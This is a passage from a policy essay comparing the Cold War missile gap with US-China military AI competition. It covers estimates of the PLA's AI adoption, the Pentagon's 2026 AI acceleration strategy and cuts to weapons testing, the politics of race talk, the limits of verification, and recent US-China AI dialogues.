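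The tests are also less exact than measurements of a missile's range. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI as imprecise and often wrong, and expect governments to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. They worry that two countries could go to war because each thought it had a good chance of winning. For that to happen, a country would have to underestimate its rival or overestimate its own forces, which is the opposite of the error behind the missile gap.

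War is the best test of a trained force, and the United States has fought one recently but China has not. Chinese analysts therefore have much better evidence about American forces than American analysts have about the PLA.

Even good evidence from a war can mislead observers about a military as a whole. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the pace of operations on the first day in Iran was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. They also warn that AI use may stay confined to a handful of offices unless the Pentagon builds up the staff, policies and infrastructure for wider use. An observer who assumed that all American forces worked like the headquarters that ran the Iran campaign would overestimate them.

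War can also speed up competition by showing governments real capabilities, without giving them false beliefs. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that smaller wars are likely to accelerate the development of military AI because they demonstrate new capabilities and spread them to other forces.

### Preparing for what a rival could do

A government may have good reason to prepare for capabilities a rival might develop, even if the rival has fielded very little. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues that policymakers should weigh competing strategies because nobody can be certain how AI will develop or change national security.

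A country's potential deserves some weight because it might quickly become actual strength in an emergency. A major war would ease several of the barriers that slow American adoption, and it might ease Chinese ones too. In the example, B could have 10 systems in service today and 60 a year after a war began.

This argument best supports preparations that are useful whatever B has and do little to alarm B, such as training testers, maintaining data and building networks that can take new software. It gives weaker support for sending unproven systems to units early, because A needs that speed only if B is already adopting AI quickly.

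### What reasons does the Pentagon's AI strategy give?

In the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum issued on 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He does not name China or any other rival country, or estimate what a rival can do, though a classified annex may contain more. If exaggerated beliefs about China were driving American policy, the strategy would be a natural place to find them.

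Hegseth attributes the race to the accelerating pace of commercial AI in the United States. He also says that American forces are ahead in using AI and must build on that lead. His department promised to "extend our lead in military AI deployment" in the accompanying announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

Unlike the calls for more missiles in the late 1950s, Hegseth's public case for speed does not depend on a claim that the United States is behind. A country that is ahead may still hurry if it fears losing its lead, and formal models of technology races predict this when the lead is narrow. The public strategy does not indicate how large Hegseth thinks the American lead is.

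The strategy sets demanding deadlines. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to produce a first demonstration. They include Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways to fight with and against AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents to help manage battles. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had to choose at least three more projects to follow these seven. The forces must have access to new commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

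Hegseth also wants officials to measure how much the forces use AI and how it affects their missions, so the strategy does not count a project as a success merely because it exists. But outsiders see the announcements first. According to Kane and Chaudhry, by August the department had missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status. A Chinese analyst who had the January memorandum but no July results would, like A, be counting projects without knowing how many had reached units.

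There is a good case for parts of the strategy even if China is far behind. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank, argues that the strategy addresses obstacles that have long kept the military from using AI widely. Offices hoard data, and software is often out of date by the time it arrives. FPRI considers slow approval the most important obstacle. Software needs an "authorization to operate" before the military can use it, and the strategy pushes offices to accept one another's approvals. Skipping a check that another office has already done properly saves time at little risk.

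### Did the Pentagon cut testing to keep up with rivals?

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, which checks whether major weapons work before the forces rely on them. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). He also wrote that redundant functions were affecting the department's ability to "rapidly and effectively deploy the best systems", as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports. These reasons concern cost and speed, not what a rival was doing.

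GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, a reduction that GAO attributes to several factors. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach the forces with unrecorded shortcomings. The office oversees many kinds of weapons, so these figures do not measure how much testing of AI has declined.

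The January 2026 strategy ties testing to competition much more directly. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and he creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said that barriers in testing and other areas now counted as "operational risks" and that "we are blowing up these barriers".

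The Pentagon has cited a race to justify letting officials waive tests. That is weaker evidence of harm than a list of waived tests would be, and some of the requirements may have served no purpose. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, think the barriers it removed should have gone long ago.

They object that the Pentagon has not built enough new checks to replace the old ones. Testing before deployment made sense for older military AI, which did one task and stayed the same, but current models do many tasks and change constantly. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose leading models it allowed on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June made reliable and controllable AI one of its four main aims, but assigned no office or money to the work. It also called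 for the armed forces to have new models within about a month.

Fielding AI too quickly could slow its adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has worked out how it fails, and then work around it. Rushing could therefore increase the number of systems that units have but do not use, which are among the hardest for outsiders to count correctly.

### Who gains from talk of a race?

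Much of the concern about race language goes back to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the dangers of both talking about a race and having one, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

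Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a stronger position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the story of an American race with China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He argues that almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of this story is in the West. In his view, the real race is between companies, most of them American, trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

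Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of companies that stood to gain from the story of an AI race. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI received a $249 million deal from the Pentagon in 2022, though this does not prove that Wang was insincere.

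Companies also use the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and companies making similar arguments, mainly in the United States but also in China.

These interests weaken the claim that perceptions of a rival drive the pace of military AI. If companies and armed services would push for speed anyway, a correct estimate of the PLA might change little. But the Minuteman order of 1961 suggests that a threat can still influence what officials do after they stop believing in it.

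The case that the race is a fiction relies on fewer independent sources than it appears to. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the later paper behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story. They also offer some evidence from government behaviour. China does not obviously act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and the US government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. By contrast, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two real and "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

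Most of this dispute is about AGI and has limited bearing on military AI. Transformer reports that China's main AI plan does not mention AGI and focuses on adopting AI across the economy. If AI's military value depends on adoption, a country that adopts AI well could be a more serious military rival than one that focuses on building the most advanced model. Evidence that China is not racing towards AGI therefore gives American planners little reassurance about the PLA.

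There is little evidence of how China has responded to American talk of a race. Contributors to a collection of Cambridge essays warn that the idea of a race could become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Chinese military experts writing in 2016–20 cited the American lead as a reason to speed up, but they did not decide how fast China moved.

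Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a more direct reaction. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This was only one remark, but the participant was reacting to an American announcement rather than to anything American forces had in service.

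## What has corrected false gaps, and would it work for military AI?

Photographs from U-2 aircraft and Corona satellites did most to end the false gaps of the 1950s, but the process took years. As Bird and Bird explain, American agencies had to prove that the Soviet Union had not deployed many ICBMs. They could do so only because the first Soviet ICBM depended on railways, which limited the area analysts had to search.

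Analysts have no such area for software, because a program that ranks targets can run in any headquarters with a suitable network. They may find proof that one PLA unit uses it, but to correct an inflated estimate they would need to prove that the other units do not, which they can hardly do.

A sample would be enough in principle. If analysts could look inside 30 PLA headquarters chosen at random and found none using a particular system, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of all headquarters used it. But outsiders cannot choose at random. They see the units the PLA puts on television, which probably have the newest equipment.

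### Substitutes for a photograph

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | What a force wants, and what it buys again | Whether the software worked | The rival may stop publishing them |
| Monitoring of data centres | The most computing a country could use | How much of it the armed forces use | Analysts may mistake capacity for output |
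| Tests of published models | What a model can do | Whether any unit has it | Secret models escape the test |
| Evidence from wars | How trained units perform | Units that did not fight | It arrives only after a war has started |
| A spy | Daily use in one headquarters | Use everywhere else | The source may lie, or die |
| Access to the rival's networks | Who logs in, and how often | Systems on other networks | It looks like the start of an attack |

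Data centres are the closest equivalent to the old missile launch sites, because large ones need buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But relying on them could repeat the mistake analysts made during the missile gap, when they worked from what Soviet factories could produce. A count of computer chips is also a measure of capacity. The number of chips limits how many large models China could train or run, but a small model that recognises ships may need only one computer on board a drone.

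Procurement records are most useful when they show follow-up purchases. A unit that pays for a second year of maintenance, or for a course to train its operators, is probably using the software, whereas a first request shows only that somebody wanted it. These records may be becoming harder to get, since the 9,000 PLA notices from 2023 and 2024 are no longer online.

A spy could learn things that satellites can't photograph, such as whether officers use a new system or work around it. Oleg Penkovsky was right about the missile gap four months before US intelligence agencies came close to the same view. But an officer in one Chinese headquarters would know much less about the whole PLA than Penkovsky knew about Soviet missiles.

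Breaking into a network might provide a better count of users, but an attack on the network would begin the same way. A government that found the intruder could not be sure whether it was facing spying or the start of an attack. Rendall and colleagues worry that a government might miss the intrusion and enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its systems.

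### Better habits of estimation

Intelligence agencies that cannot see what a rival has can still describe their uncertainty more clearly. When American agencies switched from possible to probable figures in 1960, Democrats suspected a trick. Printing both figures every year would have made the change easier to trust, and would also have helped later in the decade, when the probable figures were far too low.

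For the PLA, the possible figure would include every known project that could reach units by a stated date. The probable figure would allow for the share that fail or arrive late. Outsiders do not know that share for China, but they could start with the share for American projects, bearing in mind how far the Replicator Initiative fell short.

Printing dissents in intelligence estimates has a mixed record. During the missile gap, few people heeded the low Army and Navy figures, and Kennedy could choose the Air Force's high ones. Even a wide range of forecasts may not include the correct figure. Bird and Bird note that every agency's forecast in the August 1960 estimate was too high.

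Rivalry between the services at least gave two of them a reason to doubt the third. That check may be weaker for military AI, because every service is buying it and none obviously loses money if estimates of China's capabilities are too high.

An agency that buys no weapons has less reason to exaggerate a threat. In the 1950s, government rules left military intelligence to the armed services and largely confined the CIA to economic and scientific questions. According to Bird and Bird, the CIA's work on the bomber and missile gaps, and later on the Soviet army, led the government to widen the agency's role. This removed one source of bias, but the CIA could still be wrong for lack of information, as its own missile forecasts had shown.

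Outside reviewers have not reliably produced better estimates. The missile experts whom Allen Dulles consulted in 1959 kept the upper limit of 500 ICBMs, and Team B made several estimates worse in 1976. British analysts improved on the American figures with much the same evidence, mainly because they allowed more time between a missile's tests and its deployment. A useful reviewer of estimates about the PLA might therefore be someone who has tried to install AI software in a working military unit and knows how long it takes.

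The easiest reform is to compare a rival's fielded forces with one's own fielded forces. Setting 9,000 Chinese requests against the Maven system compares what China has asked for with software already used in a war. A fair comparison would count the units on each side that routinely use a system. The Pentagon would have to begin with its own units, because Maven's total of 50,000 users does not show how many of them rely on it.

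This comparison can be too reassuring on its own. In mid-1961 it would have correctly shown that the Soviet Union was behind in ICBMs, but ten years later the Soviet Union had more than 1,300. Planners who order weapons years ahead also need a forecast that makes the same allowance for delay and failure on both sides.

Agencies could also track the accuracy of all their forecasts, including the routine ones. Studying one famous overestimate can teach analysts to distrust high estimates, when they should be less confident in all their estimates. In the spring of 1963, Kennedy asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, for a history of the missile gap. A year later, the agencies were badly underestimating the next Soviet buildup.

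### Why inspection is hard to accept

In July 1955, around the time of the Moscow air display, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. The flights would soon have shown how few heavy bombers the Soviet Union had.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain refusals like this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arming is expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to arm less. Each could also gain by cheating, so an agreement needs monitoring. The monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but an enemy may learn from the same information where the state's weapons are or how weak it is.

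Suppose inspection ranges from 0 (none) to 10 (complete access). If the rival will trust an agreement only at level 7 or above, and inspection above level 4 endangers the inspected state, no level suits both and they keep arming. If the rival needs only level 3 and the inspected state is safe up to level 6, any level from 3 to 6 will work.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who could search any building for forbidden weapons could also learn how Saddam Hussein protected himself, and the United States wanted him gone. Iraq could not easily give inspectors enough access to reassure its enemies without also helping those enemies remove him.

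Satellites made agreement on missiles easier because each side could count the other's silos without entering them. Hardened silos and submarines also let a state allow its rival to count its missiles without expecting to lose them all in a surprise attack. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers each had and not to interfere with each other's satellites. The freeze helped American agencies forecast Soviet totals accurately. But the agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides went on to fit more of them to each missile. A limit on drones or data centres could likewise shift competition to software.

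Even the arrangements for missiles have lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this partly to the war in Ukraine and partly to American concern about China's nuclear buildup.

Military software worsens the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Inspectors would need deep access to judge it, since a count of computers does not show what they do. That access would also be more dangerous than a visit to a missile silo, because an inspector might copy a model or learn its weaknesses. If he learned that a targeting model confused lorries with missile launchers in poor light, his own army could exploit the mistake.

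The inspectors' findings would also go out of date quickly, because a unit could install different software the day they left, whereas a new missile takes years to deploy.

Nuclear specialists have worked on a similar problem. Around 2000, American and Russian experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments that could examine a warhead but show inspectors only a green or red light, which kept its design secret. A comparable device might confirm that a weapon will not fire without an officer's approval, and reveal nothing else about its software. Both governments would still have to trust the device and know that it was examining the software their rival's units actually use. Rendall and colleagues think very advanced AI could also help monitor arms control agreements.

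### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to keep humans in control. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to value them more for steadying the overall relationship. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

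Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI when they met in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place that September as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice on the subject. Trade and finance officials may know enough to discuss chips and commercial models, but they are less likely to know what software army units use.

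Later that month, at the White House, the two presidents agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

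Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". But Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that the new arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and are not arms control. She judges them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make accidental escalation less likely. By that standard they could be valuable, because a message through the channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's software failure for an attack. It would not reveal how many units had the software.

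In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests would make claims about models easier to compare, but they would not measure adoption.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Xinhua's more general account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for guarding against AI's security risks and keeping it under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, as of 28 November,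 neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The words "major" and "involved" can be interpreted very loosely. An officer who approves 300 targets in an hour is involved in every decision but has only 12 seconds for each. Outsiders would struggle to tell that officer from one who studies each target carefully. Rendall and colleagues also warn that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state that wrongly believed it was falling behind could be tempted in the same way.

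Talks can provide intelligence even if they produce no agreement. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) say the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read that would have a good reason to say less, which is a small-scale version of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

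Perry World House thinks cooperation may have better prospects on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. The two governments can already build on the 2024 statement, and a promise about nuclear launches concerns far fewer people and systems than one about all military AI.

Openness could also make the competition worse. Formal models of technology races predict that rivals who learn they are close will take more risks if a small lead matters greatly. Neither government can know before exchanging information whether what it learns will calm or alarm it. The best American and Chinese AI models appear to be only months apart, so sharing test results might intensify the race. Figures on military units trained to use AI might reveal a larger gap, but armed forces have more reason to keep those secret.

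### Eisenhower's restraint

Eisenhower had to decide how much to build before any of these remedies had settled the question. He turned down requests for more B-52s and refused to pay for the shelters the Gaither committee had recommended. But Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that the United States began or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, Eisenhower told Congress that the bomber gap had always been a fiction and that the missile gap showed every sign of being one too.

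Eisenhower could not show Congress the U-2 photographs behind some of his doubts. The Soviet government had tracked the flights on radar, so secrecy hid them more from Americans than from Moscow. But publishing the pictures would have meant admitting that the United States was violating Soviet airspace, and Khrushchev would have had to respond in public. After the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960 and Eisenhower took responsibility, a summit in Paris collapsed within weeks.

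Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints and hopes for arms control. The pause avoided confrontations, but it also deprived him of evidence he could have used to resist demands for more missiles. Even after the flights resumed, they did not cover enough of the country to prove that the gap did not exist.

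A president with secret evidence that Chinese military AI was weak would have an even better reason not to publish it. Soviet generals learned nothing new from a picture of an empty Soviet airfield, but Chinese engineers who read that their model failed in fog would learn what to repair, and perhaps how the Americans had found out. The president could show the evidence privately to a few members of Congress from both parties, but it might leak, and Bird and Bird list selective leaks of intelligence among the pressures that fed the missile gap.

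A leader who resists an alarm may also be wrong. In 1965 McNamara saw no sign that the Soviet Union wanted to match the American missile force, but it was about to do so. A mistake would have been less dangerous for Eisenhower than for most leaders, because he had well over 1,000 bombers and was already developing Polaris and Minuteman. For military AI, the nearest equivalent would be networks, testers and trained staff that let a force adopt new software quickly if a reassuring estimate proved false.

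American officials say publicly that the United States is ahead, so a president could argue against haste today without secret photographs. But officials have drawn a different conclusion from the lead. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve it, and in November, Bessent called it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
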